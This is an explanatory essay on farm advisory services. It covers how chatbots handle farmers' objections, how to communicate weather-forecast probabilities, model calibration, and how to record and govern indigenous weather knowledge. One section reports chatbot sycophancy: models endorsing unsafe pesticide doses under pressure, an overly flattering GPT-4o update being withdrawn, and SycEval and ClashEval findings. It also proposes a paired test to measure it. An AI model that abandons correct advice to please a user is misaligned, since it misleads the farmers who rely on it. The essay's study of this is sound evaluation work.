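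Suppose a farmer tells a chatbot that she never plants beans in the lower half of her field because cold air settles there. If no document in the chatbot's library covers this, its search will return the usual planting calendar. The language model then has several paragraphs of official advice and one sentence from her, and it may repeat the calendar's advice in more polite wording. Adding such knowledge to the library requires careful recording, but the model should at least be able to use it in the same conversation.

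Missing details about the farm cause similar problems. Agronomists who helped the AIEP team write test questions struggled to come up with challenging ones that had a single correct answer everywhere. The answer often depended on information that the farmer has but the model lacks: what grew there before, how much fertiliser she had already used and what she could afford.

Singh and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On a scale that combines completeness with precision, the trained model averaged 61% on irrigation, 45% on when to harvest, and 23% on when to harvest vegetables. They explain that harvest timing depends on the variety, the weather and the market, which fixed facts don't capture well. Their experts agreed on doses more than 90% of the time, but less often on topics such as organic methods or timing under local conditions.

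A chatbot should treat a farmer's objection to a dose differently from her objection to a harvest date. If it was trained on expert facts, it has good reason to stick to its recommended dose unless she reports something unusual. It has less reason to stick to its harvest date, because that answer was weak to begin with and she can see the crop.

### Agreeing too easily

The opposite error is sycophancy, giving users the answer they seem to want instead of the best one. A sycophantic chatbot might correctly advise against doubling a pesticide dose, then endorse the double dose when the farmer insists that all her neighbours use it.

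Farmers may well like a chatbot that agrees with them. In early user tests by the International Food Policy Research Institute, trust in FarmerChat rose when its advice matched farmers' own experience, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*. That is reasonable, since experience is evidence, but it also means a chatbot could gain trust just by agreeing. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company said this happened partly because its training gave too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

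*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro responded to objections on mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. They went from wrong to right in 43.5% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%.

Whether that is a good result depends on how often the first answer was wrong. If it was wrong 60% of the time, for example, the models accepted about 73% of the justified objections (43.5 / 60) and 37% of the unjustified ones (14.7 / 40). A chatbot that gives up more than a third of its correct answers when challenged would be unreliable for advice on pesticide doses.

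Plain objections worked best for correcting a model's wrong answers, while objections that cited a source were the most likely to make it abandon a correct one. A farmer can cite a source when she repeats a pesticide seller's leaflet, but not when she reports what she sees.

These models are now old, and newer ones may be less likely to change their answers when a user disagrees. But farming chatbots often use small, cheap models, so results for the best models may not apply to them. Pezego's default model, for example, was GPT-5.4 nano.

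Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied a related conflict in *ClashEval*, where a document in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. They gave GPT-4o and five other models documents with altered facts, including drug doses. The models chose the false information over their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time. They did this less often when the false figure was further from the truth.

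Ignoring wildly implausible figures is usually sensible, because many are errors. But if models treat farmers' reports the same way, they will tend to ignore the surprising facts that matter most, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

The companies that make the underlying models want them to avoid both errors. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for its models, stated in 2025 that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how a user phrases the question. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should be honest even when honesty is unwelcome, and should respect people's right to make their own decisions.

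If a farmer doubts the forecast but gives no reason, a chatbot can keep its estimate and still help her wait to plant if she can't afford to lose the seed.

### The same objection, right and wrong

None of the farming evaluations above includes a farmer who objects, so they can't show whether a chatbot more often gives in when the farmer is wrong or holds firm when the farmer is right. A paired test could measure both errors. Each pair would have the same question, first answer and objection, but the farmer would be right in one version and wrong in the other.

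Suppose the chatbot advises a cotton farmer not to irrigate yet because her soil should still be damp, and she replies that the soil is dry and she wants to water today. In one version, she adds that she dug down a hand's depth and the soil crumbled. In the other, she says the surface is dusty but the soil underneath still sticks together when she squeezes it. Agronomists would decide beforehand that the chatbot should change its advice in the first version and keep it in the second.

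The versions have to give the chatbot different information. If only the real soil differed, even a perfect chatbot would have to guess. A third version could leave out the digging, to test whether the chatbot asks about it.

Here are invented results for three chatbots:

| Chatbot | Changes its answer when the farmer is right | Changes its answer when she is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
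| Stubborn | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Sycophantic | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Attentive | 80% | 15% | 65 points |

The stubborn chatbot would score highest on a test that included only mistaken farmers, and the sycophantic one would if the farmers were always right. The last column shows that neither chatbot's response depends much on the content of the farmer's objection. That column uses the same calculation as the HK score, with justified objections in place of rainy days.

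With 200 pairs, each percentage in the first two columns would have a standard error of at most about 3.5 points, which is small enough to tell these chatbots apart. The pairs could be written from the thousands of expert-checked questions and answers that Digital Green has published. The first pairs should cover subjects on which experts agree, so that the test doesn't penalise a chatbot for taking one reasonable side.

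Researchers could then repeat each pair with small changes. The farmer might mention 40 years of experience, cite a leaflet or object three times in a row. She should also speak some of her objections in Hindi or Swahili, because a chatbot that handles typed English well will still fail if it transcribes "mushroom" as "mosquitoes". The test should record changes in confidence separately, because a chatbot may become less confident without changing its recommendation.

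The difference in the last column weights both errors equally, but for many questions one does more harm than the other. Watering damp cotton a few days early mostly wastes water, while spraying the wrong herbicide can kill the whole crop. For questions about chemicals, a developer might reasonably prefer a chatbot that is slower to defer to the farmer, even if farmers who are right sometimes have to call an extension officer.

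## How should an adviser say how unsure it is?

An adviser should give the chance of the event that would hurt the farmer, because farmers with different costs should act at different levels of risk. In a large trial in India, coffee farmers trusted forecasts with percentages more than those without. But many farmers misread percentages, and even a farmer who reads them correctly can decide badly if the forecast is wrong for her village.

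### Two farmers and a 30% risk

An adviser that tells a farmer only that "rain is coming" has already decided how much risk the farmer should take. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that the first rains will be a false onset. The adviser might round this to "rain is coming", since the rains will more likely last than fail. That message suits a farmer who can easily replant, but it could ruin one who can't.

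Forecasters have a simple method for such decisions, called the cost-loss rule. A farmer can pay a cost *C* to protect herself against an event that would otherwise cost her *L*. If she protects herself, she pays *C* whatever happens. If she doesn't, she loses *L* with probability *p*, which is *pL* on average. Protection therefore pays when *C* is less than *pL*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*

Here, protection means waiting to plant, and *C* is what she loses by starting late.

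| | Cost of waiting | Loss if early planting fails | Wait if the risk is above | Average loss from planting at 30% risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer who would lose her crop | 20 | 100 | 20% | 30 | Wait |
| Neighbour who could replant | 20 | 50 | 40% | 15 | Plant |

If the adviser tells both to plant, she is worse off by 10 on average. If it tells both to wait, he is worse off by 5. If it gives them the percentage, each can choose correctly. This is what the proof that probabilities serve varied farmers better means in practice.

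The rule only compares averages, though. A farmer who would have to sell land after a failed crop might reasonably count the loss as 200 instead of 100, which lowers her threshold to 10%. The rule also treats the decision as final, but a farmer who waits a week gets a new forecast, so waiting is worth somewhat more than the table shows.

The percentage has to describe an event that matters for the decision. Surendra and colleagues studied a forecast service for coffee farmers in Karnataka, India, run by the Coffee Board of India and Precision Development (PxD). The service matched its percentages to each month's work. In July, up to 2.5 inches of rain in five days suits pest control, but more than that calls for precautions. Farmers heard the chance of exceeding 2.5 inches if the model's middle estimate was above that amount, and the chance of any rain if it was lower.

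That is sensible, but it can leave out a risk the farmer needs to know about. With a middle estimate of 2.3 inches, the chance of exceeding 2.5 inches might be 45%, and a farmer who should take precautions at 20% would not be told.

### Choosing the likelier forecast

Farmers can use the cost-loss rule only if they understand the percentage. The roulette-wheel games in Zimbabwe suggested that subsistence farmers can respond to changing odds. In 2023, Surendra and colleagues used forecasts to test 1,212 coffee farmers in Karnataka.

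In one game, farmers saw forecasts for two villages, such as a 60% and a 90% chance of rain, and told a tea seller which village to visit. Tea sells better in the rain, but other rounds involved goods that sell better on dry days, so always choosing the higher number didn't work. Farmers chose the better village about 87% of the time, and about three points less often when the previous forecast had been wrong.

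In another game, the farmers decided whether to irrigate coffee before it flowered, and they paid attention to the size of the forecast probability. As the forecast chance of rain rose from 10% to 90%, the share of farmers who changed the decision they had made without a forecast rose by roughly 45 to 50 percentage points.

PxD's *Customized Weather Forecasts for Improved Farmer Decision Making* (2024) concludes from these games that most farmers understand probabilities well, which seems too generous. Among farmers who had first watched an unrelated video, only 40% showed that they understood probability when tested, and 16% interpreted weather forecasts correctly. A video lesson on probability raised the share who understood probability by about six points but barely changed the share who interpreted forecasts correctly.

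These results can all be true, because a farmer can see that 90% is more than 60% without knowing what either number means. To decide whether to plant early, she has to compare 30% with her own threshold, and the games didn't test that. In the irrigation game, a good decision earned five points and a bad one lost five, so the right threshold was 50% for everyone.

### Eight out of ten what?

Forecasts often leave out what a percentage refers to. A "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means that it rains after about 30 of every 100 forecasts like this one, but it can sound like rain over 30% of the district or for 30% of the day.

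In its voice calls, PxD explained an 80% chance by telling farmers that "it will rain 8 out of 10 times". That is friendlier than a percentage, but it doesn't specify what the 10 times refer to. "It rains on eight out of ten days with a forecast like this" would be clearer.

For the start of the season, an adviser could express the chance as a number of years, such as "In ten years with a forecast like this, the first rains would fail in about three." A field officer could also show the forecast with ten beans, like those the Telangana researchers used. Both methods are proposals, since the Karnataka trials didn't compare beans or past years with percentages.

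An adviser can also give a range of dates. In the 2024 pilot, 850,000 farmers in Telangana received a nine-day range for the monsoon's arrival about 40 days ahead, according to Precision Development. EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, quotes researchers who argue that a range makes the underlying probabilities easy for farmers to understand.

A range without a percentage is probably easier, but farmers may take it as a guarantee. Judging by the past errors of the forecast in the Telangana trial, the rains would start outside a nine-day range about half the time, which a farmer should know before hiring labourers for those nine days.

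### Do percentages lower trust?

A common objection is that people lose trust in an adviser who admits it might be wrong. The Karnataka service was a good test of this because it phoned forecasts to more than 27,000 farmers and randomly chose which villages heard percentages.

PxD reports that farmers responded better to "There is a 60% chance of 1 inch or more rain", followed by a middle estimate of 1.3 inches, than to "1.3 inches of rain is expected". Those who heard the percentage trusted the forecast's accuracy more, had more precise expectations of the coming weather, and were more likely to make the service their main source of forecasts.

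This is the most direct evidence against the objection, but PxD's summary doesn't include the size of the differences. The service also gave the percentage alongside the expected amount, so the result supports giving both. About 97% of the farmers in the games could read, so percentages may work less well for less literate smallholders.

Either format seems better than nothing. In a small phone survey described in PxD's *Lab-in-the-field and Weather Forecast Service Experiment with Coffee Farmers*, about 51% of farmers who received forecasts expected roughly the right amount of rain, compared with 37% of those who didn't, though this difference could be due to chance.

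However, Surendra and colleagues found no sign that giving percentages kept farmers answering calls after a wrong forecast. When forecast rain didn't come, farmers who had heard percentages were about ten percentage points less likely to answer the next call, compared with about eight points for those who had heard only an amount. The difference is too small to mean much, but farmers given a percentage should have been more forgiving if they had taken it as a warning that the rain might not come.

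Explaining uncertainty in separate calls did more harm than good. Some villages received six extra calls over about two months, explaining percentages and warning that forecasts are sometimes wrong. Farmers there answered about 3% fewer forecast calls. The explanations slightly reduced the effect of wrong forecasts, but the researchers' estimates imply that even a farmer who received only wrong forecasts would have answered no more calls with the explanations than without them.

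In another small survey, farmers who received the explanations were eight percentage points less likely to report trusting the forecasts they used. This may support the objection, but the same farmers also answered fewer of the service's ordinary farming calls, so they may have been tired of being called. A short explanation inside the forecast itself would avoid that problem.

India's 2025 monsoon messages also went through several rounds of testing with farmers, according to PxD (2025). Aitken and colleagues stress that such testing is essential because how well people understand probabilities depends on phrasing and context.

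The plan for a trial in Odisha lists farmers' understanding of probability as one of the outcomes (Harigaya 2025, *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*). Farmers in 57 blocks received voice calls as well as texts, while those in 61 others received only texts (PxD, *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*). The trial can show whether hearing a forecast helps people understand it, but not which wording is clearest.

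### How sure a chatbot sounds

A weather service can check its percentages against the outcomes of years of forecasts. When a chatbot gives a pesticide dose with "90% sure" attached, that number is usually just more generated text, and it may have little to do with how often such answers are right.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and scored them with the Brier score. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random but gives honest odds.

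A model can easily have a worse Brier score than a random guesser, even if it is right much more often. On a four-choice test, someone who guesses at random and claims 25% confidence each time scores about 0.19, where lower is better. A model that is right 70% of the time but always assigns 100% confidence to its answer scores 0.30.

Weaker models can be far too confident. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that got 16% to 29% of answers right on a ten-choice test stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. These tests weren't about farming, but any farming chatbot built on a small model could have the same problem.

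Stated confidence can still be useful for ranking answers. On questions about software development, *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) found that models were right more often when their stated confidence was higher, although all of them overestimated their accuracy. A developer could correct for this by checking past answers. If agronomists find that only 60% of a chatbot's "90% sure" answers are right, the chatbot should show farmers 60% instead. This correction can't help rank answers from a model that gives 95% for all of them.

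A model's internal signals may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal that tracked accuracy well but was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Steering the stated confidence towards that signal reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. A nonprofit that rents a model from an AI company usually can't do this, because it has no access to the model's internal calculations.

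Many chatbots write "I'm not sure" instead of giving a number. A farmer who reads that should rely on the answer less, but this helps her only if the chatbot hedges more often when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges on 30, including 15 of the wrong ones. A farmer who checks every hedged answer with an extension officer makes 30 calls and catches 15 mistakes. If the chatbot hedged at random, 30 calls would catch about six.

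Explaining why the adviser is unsure is also more helpful than just saying "I'm not sure." If it says "The dose depends on the age of your plants, which you haven't told me," the farmer knows what information to provide.

She also shouldn't take a drop in the chatbot's stated confidence as proof that it has considered her objection. In the conversations that *Not One Belief* (2026) analysed, stated confidence changed mostly in one small model, and the changes depended on the conversation's length, not on the evidence.

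For weather, the chatbot can avoid most of these problems by passing on the weather model's percentage and never making up its own. It should not replace the number with words, because a language model could easily turn a 30% chance of a false onset into "unlikely", and the farmer with a 20% threshold would then plant.

### When the model and the signs disagree

Suppose a farmer tells a chatbot that she expects a dry day because there was heavy dew, while the model forecasts rain. The chatbot could reply like this, with invented numbers:

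> The model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, but the heavy dew you reported suggests a dry day. In this village, it rained on 14 of the last 20 days when the model gave about 70%. Of the last 20 days that followed heavy dew, 13 stayed dry. When the model and the dew disagreed like this, it rained on 5 of 12 days. A new forecast comes at six this evening, and I suggest waiting until then to spread fertiliser if you can.

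The reply shows both forecasts and each one's record for the same place and lead time. A model's record on next-day forecasts would not help a farmer who is asking about the start of the season.

The 12 days when the sources disagreed are the most relevant, because their separate records don't show which one to believe when they conflict. It rained on five of those days, but with so few days to go on, the true chance of rain could be from about 15% to 72%. The chatbot should therefore give the count instead of saying "42%". Often nobody will have counted, and it should tell her that too.

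Different disagreements need different evidence to settle them. If the farmer and the chatbot disagree about whether last night's rain reached her field, she can dig a hole or look at a gauge. If they disagree about tomorrow's rain, an updated forecast or cloud building over the sea may help. Whether the onset is false is harder to settle, because she has to plant weeks before anyone can be sure the rains have lasted.

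This format is a proposal, and most of the rice farmers Nyadzi interviewed preferred a single combined forecast to two separate ones. A chatbot could therefore start with one combined percentage when there are enough records to calculate it, and give the details to farmers who ask.

The coffee service already does part of this by telling farmers, when it introduces itself, how often its forecasts have been right in their district over the past six years. An earlier version of the offer gave figures of 92% for Chikmagalur and 96% for Kodagu. Those figures probably overstate the service's skill, because the region gets about three times India's average rainfall, and someone who forecast rain every time during the monsoon might be right nearly as often. Giving farmers that comparison too would be more honest.

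### Right for the district, wrong for the farm

A farmer can understand a percentage and still be misled by it. Suppose false onsets follow 30 of every 100 forecasts that give a 30% risk. The forecast is calibrated for the district as a whole, but false onsets follow 45 of every 100 such forecasts on the dry side of the hills and only 15 on the wet side.

Both farmers apply the rule correctly but make the wrong choice, because they use 30% instead of the figure for their own side. The farmer who could replant lives on the dry side, where the figure is 45%. He plants because 30% is below his threshold of 40%, but he should wait. The farmer who would lose her crop lives on the wet side, where the figure is 15%. She waits because 30% is above her threshold of 20%, but she should plant.

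The Indian monsoon forecasts could have this problem. Aitken and colleagues found their blend well calibrated, but their charts appear to combine all the grid squares. Good calibration over the whole area doesn't guarantee it in any one square, let alone in one village.

A forecast labelled with a place name may not be for that place. Surendra and colleagues found a website whose forecast for Somwarpet, in Karnataka's coffee country, was for an airport in the neighbouring state of Kerala. Farmers told the researchers that they mistook district or block forecasts for village ones because some platforms put the village's name on them.

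The remedy is to compare local forecasts with local rain, which takes time. After 100 forecasts of a 30% chance, the event should normally have happened about 21 to 39 times if the forecasts are right, so a true rate of 45% would probably be noticeable. After ten forecasts, it could easily be missed. Daily rain forecasts could provide enough cases within a few years, but the rains start only once a year. To check onset forecasts, forecasters would have to combine records from many villages with similar land and weather. Until they have done so, the adviser should tell the farmer that the 30% is for the district and that nobody has checked it on the farmer's side of the hills.

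## How can unwritten local knowledge be put into an advisory system?

The most promising way is to ask people for their forecasts and compare these with the rain that follows, because nobody has to explain their method. Interviews and lists of signs preserve more of the reasoning but lose much of the judgement used in reading several signs together. The records so far are patchy, and it's often unclear who should control them.

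### What a checklist leaves out

Elders in farming communities east of Mount Kenya watch for signs that the October rains are approaching. Swallows start to arrive in mid-September. Late September and early October bring the worst heat, along with headaches, aching joints and great thirst. The last sign is a cool afternoon breeze a few days before the rain. Warue, Mucheke and colleagues (2026) collected these signs in interviews with 81 people aged 65 or over for *When the Emerald wood dove calls, the earth prepares to drink*.

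In a checklist with one box for each sign, a cool breeze in August would count the same as one that ends the October heat. The checklist would also leave out how the elders use one sign to confirm another. They are more confident of rain when the cattle grow restless and the wind also turns. They also take flowering trees and sneezing as confirming each other, but pollen from the flowers causes the sneezing, so the sneezing adds little evidence.

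Warue and colleagues didn't compare the signs with rainfall records, so nobody knows how much skill a checklist would lose. It would probably lose some if the order and combination of signs matter as much as the elders think.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people can use but can't fully put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he gave the example of someone who can recognise one face among a thousand but can't say how. He added that a witness can still convey much of this knowledge to the police by picking from pictures of noses and mouths.

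People can put much local forecasting knowledge into words. An elder can easily say that farmers should prepare their land when the coral tree flowers. But she may not be able to say how much weight to give the flowers when other signs, such as calm cattle and the wind, conflict with them.

The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that practical knowledge is also tied to a place. A ship's captain knows how to navigate but hands over to a local pilot to enter a harbour, because the pilot knows its currents and sandbars. A system could record every Mount Kenya sign correctly and still mislead farmers elsewhere. Around Mount Kenya, a halo around the moon is a sign of good weather and a big harvest, while in northern Ghana it is a sign of rain within three days.

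### Turning interviews into rules

Interviews depend more than other methods on people putting their knowledge into words. Fajrillah, Hartanto and Nugroho (2026), in *From narrative to machine-readable logic*, interviewed 17 Indonesian fishermen, checked the results with eight community leaders and produced 33 coded warning signs. Each code records what people observe, what it predicts and what they should do. A computer can then apply rules such as "if the sea is calm and the water level suddenly drops, expect a tsunami and stay away from the shore".

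These rules can include combinations of signs, which matters because the fishermen rarely act on just one. They might move to higher ground if they noticed restless animals and strange waves in clear weather, but usually not for restless animals alone. However, 33 signs that can each be present or absent have more than eight billion possible combinations, too many to describe in an interview. Fajrillah and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules may not capture how people interpret several signs at once.

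The team then surveyed 438 fishermen about how much they trusted the signs. Every tsunami sign got a 100% rating for accuracy, but this measures trust rather than how often the signs are right. The survey asked fishermen to think back to major disasters, and someone who remembers restless animals before a tsunami is unlikely to remember all the times animals were restless and no wave came. If animals were restless without a tsunami on five days a year, and a tsunami came once in 20 years, the sign would give about 100 false alarms for each correct warning.

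A sudden drop in sea level got the same rating, although it is a much more reliable sign because it is often the first part of a tsunami to reach the shore.

### Tapping pictures in an app

The DROP app, which Sutanto and colleagues tested in northern Ghana, requires less explanation from farmers. A farmer taps pictures of the signs she has seen, much as Polanyi's witness picks out a picture of a nose. The 14 signs include ants, ducks, dew, snails and strong wind. She also forecasts how much rain will fall, from none to 20 mm or more. On 16 June 2022, 12 farmers sent forecasts after seeing ants and wind. All of them expected rain, but half expected only a little.

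The app therefore records the farmer's judgement as well as the signs she saw. It doesn't record how many ants she saw, which sign came first or anything outside its list of signs. The list leaves out butterflies because the farmers who helped to choose the signs didn't pick them, although butterflies had done best in Nyadzi's test in the same part of Ghana. The farmers' forecasts had moderate skill, but less than the scientific forecast.

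Farmers had the most trouble entering soil moisture, which they normally judge by hand. The app needs the current moisture as a percentage to make its moisture forecast. The researchers had taught farmers to estimate this by feeling the soil, but only about five farmers in each group of roughly 20 entered it. Most found it complicated, and some preferred to look at the field. They could probably tell whether the soil was fit for sowing, so "Would you sow today?" might have been a better question.

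Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana built a similar tool, the Smart Indigenous Weather App, with the national meteorological agency. DIPPER Lab, the university group behind the app, reports in *From Research to Impact* that the team first checked local signs against satellite and weather records. Then 25 farmers with rain gauges used the app to forecast no, small, medium or heavy rain over the next 12 or 24 hours, according to Zindi's *Ghana’s Indigenous Intel Challenge* (2025).

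Zindi, which runs data science contests, offered $2,500 in prizes for the best rain predictions from these records. The contest showed how hard such data are to use. One contestant, datawhiz (2025), pointed out in *Missing indicators* that more than 90% of the values for signs were missing. A Zindi organiser replied that some farmers didn't update the app.

About 88% of the entries were "no rain", and *Winning Solution to Ghana's Indigenous Intel Challenge* (Wainaina, 2025) found that most farmers were accurate only for that category.

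The signs themselves added little to the third-placed model, which relied mainly on who had sent the report and from where, according to IamIman (2025) in *3rd Place*. IamIman also found that rain was heaviest in midweek, especially on Wednesdays, and Wainaina found that midweek predictions were more accurate. Rainfall should not depend on the day of the week, so these patterns probably come from chance or from when farmers used the app, and a model that learned them would learn little about the weather.

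DIPPER Lab also says early evaluations with more than 100 farmers suggest the app could raise crop productivity by up to 40%. That is the developer's best case, and measuring the real gain would require a comparison with similar farmers who don't have the app.

### Measuring rain on the farm

A rain gauge can check a farmer's forecast without her having to explain how she made it. It measures the rain where she made the forecast, which a distant weather station can't do. But a simple gauge may miss light rain. Farmers in Nyadzi's study recorded between 22 and 49 rainy days in seven months, depending on the community, while the national agency recorded more, mostly because it counted more days with a little rain. A farmer who correctly forecast drizzle could be marked wrong because her gauge looked dry.

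Timing can cause similar errors. The farmers in Nyadzi's study made their forecasts at six in the morning for the next 24 hours, but they read their gauges at nine and assigned the rain to the previous day. If a farmer correctly forecast rain for Monday and it fell at seven that morning, the record would show the rain under Sunday.

The DROP app has a bigger mismatch. Its same-day forecast runs from nine in the morning until midnight, while farmers read their gauges at nine the next morning. Unless researchers adjust for this, a storm at three in the morning will count against a farmer who correctly forecast a dry day. The simplest solution is to make the forecast cover the same 24 hours as the gauge.

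### Agreeing on a forecast in a meeting

The Nganyi, a clan of rainmakers in western Kenya, pass their knowledge on by word of mouth. According to *Archiving Nganyi Weatherlore and Connecting with Modern Science of Rain Prediction*, their songs, poems, proverbs and legends describe and protect this knowledge. Moore (2010) reports that, in a project with meteorologists, the rainmakers made their own seasonal forecast and then met researchers who compared it with a scientific one, and the two sides reached a consensus.

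*Meteorologists Meeting Rainmakers* (Guthiga and Newsham, 2011) reports that both sides were sceptical at first and had to negotiate how to work together. But the partnership has lasted. Kenya's weather service opened a local radio station and resource centre in 2015, according to The Communication Initiative. *Traditional rainmakers to help Met experts in predicting weather* (The Star, 2025) reports that the service was still combining Nganyi forecasts with its own.

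Meetings suit knowledge that is hard to write down, because the rainmakers can weigh all their signs together and answer questions without having to list the signs. But a consensus can hide who was right. If the rainmakers expect a wet season and the meteorologists expect a dry one, a meeting that settles on "normal" records only a forecast that neither side believed.

Guthiga and Newsham found that the two sides' forecasts agreed well, but this doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate. Two forecasters who each chose one of three rainfall categories at random would agree in one season out of three on average. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the consensus forecasts with measured rain.

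Someone who has seen a contrary sign may also keep quiet in a meeting if a respected elder or a scientist speaks first. To prevent this, everyone could record a forecast privately before the discussion. In Tanzania, local forecasters in four districts met every two weeks to refine their forecasts for the March to May 2025 season, according to CAN Tanzania (2025). If groups like these also kept each person's first forecast, they could eventually find out whether discussion improves the forecasts.

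### Letting a person change the answer

A farmer can tell an extension officer that the crop looks wrong without having to fit her knowledge into a set form, and the officer can ask questions or go and see it. Like the harbour pilot, the officer may also have useful local knowledge. In the Ghanaian pest app, for example, officers added the names of pesticides sold nearby.

However, what the officer learns usually stays with the officer. An advisory system could retain some of it by saving the original advice, the officer's change and what happened in the field. After a few hundred cases, its developers could check whether the changes had helped, even if the officers never explained them. The test of the pest app didn't measure whether officers' changes helped.

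### Scoring forecasts without asking for reasons

Researchers can use a rain gauge to test the forecasts of the *sabanda* as easily as anyone else's, although Nyadzi left these forecasters out, partly because they don't use signs. Researchers can also test the forecasts of herders north-west of Nairobi who, according to ILRI, a livestock research institute, predict rain by examining the intestines of a slaughtered goat. Scoring these forecasts doesn't require believing in the method, although seasonal ones would still take decades to test.

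In Ada East, by contrast, Gbangou and colleagues gave each sign a fixed meaning. If a farmer saw ants carrying eggs but doubted it would rain because the wind was wrong, the ants still counted as a forecast of rain. The scores therefore measure the signs and leave out the farmer's judgement about when to ignore them.

Scoring local forecasts can also show which forecasters to rely on. Nyadzi chose well-regarded farmers who said they could predict the most rainfall events out of ten. Even so, the best of the 12 predicted 61% of rainy days and the worst only 16%. The best may have scored higher by forecasting rain more often, since these figures don't count false alarms. But the gap is large enough that an adviser shouldn't treat all respected forecasters alike.

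To score a farmer fairly, a system needs dated forecasts made before the outcome, rain measured nearby over the same hours, and reports from days when she saw no signs. An invented record might look like this:

| Day | Signs | Chance of rain she gave at 8 a.m. | Had she heard another forecast? | Rain from 9 a.m. to 9 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ants, sea wind | 70% | No | 12 mm |
| Tuesday | Looked and saw none | 40% | No | 0 mm |
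| Wednesday | No report | No report | No report | 3 mm |
| Thursday | Heavy dew | 10% | Yes, on the radio | 0 mm |

Days when the farmer looks for ants and sees none are as important as days when she sees them. If rain follows on six out of ten days of each kind, seeing ants doesn't help her predict rain.

Wednesday is different because the blank could mean that she saw nothing or that she didn't open the app. The app needs a button for "I looked and saw nothing" so that a missing report isn't counted as "no signs". Her score will also be higher if she reports only when she feels sure than if she makes a forecast every day.

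A farmer's score is of little use for judging her neighbour's forecasts, and it won't help anyone predict rain after she dies. If a tree she uses as a sign disappears, her score may fall without showing why. An app should therefore ask for her forecast first and then the signs she based it on, so that other people can learn them.

### Who takes part

Up to five of the 22 farmers in the Ada East trial dropped out or didn't answer some of the final questions, even though the team had provided phones, data and regular help (Gbangou, Sarku and colleagues, 2020, *Coproducing Weather Forecast Information with and for Smallholder Farmers in Ghana*). If farmers whose forecasts go badly are more likely to leave, the average score of those who remain will be too high.

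Showing farmers their results may give them a reason to continue. The KNUST team went through charts of the app's predictions with users, according to DIPPER Lab's *SIWA evaluation ends with increased farmer adoption, stronger trust in data-driven forecasts*.

IamIman found that some farmers in the KNUST records were ten times as active as others. A model trained on all the reports together would learn mostly from the most active farmers, who may not be the best forecasters. Scoring each farmer separately would reduce this problem.

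A project that recruits mostly men could miss knowledge that women have. Only four of the 22 farmers in Ada East were women. The DROP project recruited equal numbers of men and women, and the women explained that groundnuts are best harvested when the soil is neither too wet nor too dry, and then need three to five days of sun. KNUST has a separate programme, ObaaSIWA, to include women.

Language barriers also exclude people. The DROP app was in English, but on average only four people in each group of 20 spoke it, and some relied on others to get the forecasts. When a relative or neighbour enters a farmer's forecast, the system may score the helper's opinion instead of the farmer's.

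### Forecasts that are no longer independent

A farmer's forecast adds less to a model's forecast if she has already seen the model's. In Ada East, the researchers sent a daily scientific forecast to the WhatsApp group that included the farmers who were recording signs. The DROP app also shows farmers both the model's forecast and their neighbours' forecasts.

Hearing a forecast may even change which signs people report. Elders near Mount Kenya told Warue and colleagues that when they hear a weather report on the radio, they start looking for signs of rain. A farmer who expects rain may notice ants she would otherwise have missed.

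Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a farmer and a model are each right 70% of the time on both rainy and dry days. If they make their forecasts independently and both predict rain, the chance of rain is 84%. If she copies the model on half the days, the chance is 75%. If she always copies it, the chance is 70%, the same as with the model alone. An advisory system that assumed independence would calculate 84% in all three cases.

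The app should therefore save her forecast before showing her any other, and ask whether she has already heard one. It can then show her the model's forecast. The researchers could also record a second forecast from her after that, to find out whether seeing the model's improves hers.

### Who controls the knowledge?

Warue and colleagues interviewed 81 elders, and 69 gave final approval for the researchers to use what they had said if it was credited to the community. "This knowledge is not mine; it belongs to the community," one elder explained. An individual's consent may therefore not be enough, because a person who taps "I agree" in an app may be sharing knowledge that others also own.

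Some communities have reasons to keep their methods private. *Science of the Elders* (Onyango, Ouma and Ogallo, 2010) reports that the Nganyi encouraged people to see their forecasting as mystical, partly to gain respect and partly to protect their knowledge. If a company put the signs they use to forecast into a paid app, the clan could lose its status and any share of the benefit.

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are meant to prevent this. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. In an advisory system, following them could mean giving the community free forecasts, letting it decide who may use its records, and agreeing in advance what happens if it withdraws. Withdrawal is difficult once a developer has trained a model on the records, because deleting them doesn't remove what the model learned,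 and the developer would normally have to retrain it without them.

The principles aren't law, but some countries have similar rules. Kenya's Protection of Traditional Knowledge and Cultural Expressions Act of 2016 requires people who want to use a community's traditional knowledge to get the community's informed consent first. In 2025 the engineering association IEEE published a recommended practice for recording where Indigenous peoples' data come from. That would make it easier to credit a community after its data have been passed on several times.

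The case for open sharing is also strong. More than 900 people joined the KNUST contest, and within weeks outsiders had pointed out the missing signs and described the odd midweek pattern. Few people would have noticed these problems if the university had kept the data to itself. Sharing also lets researchers combine small datasets and can preserve knowledge that might otherwise die with the last people who have it.

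Fajrillah and colleagues kept the interviews and survey answers private under the terms of consent to protect the fishermen, and said they might share anonymised or combined data on request. This is reasonable for interviews, which could identify people, but it makes the results harder to check.

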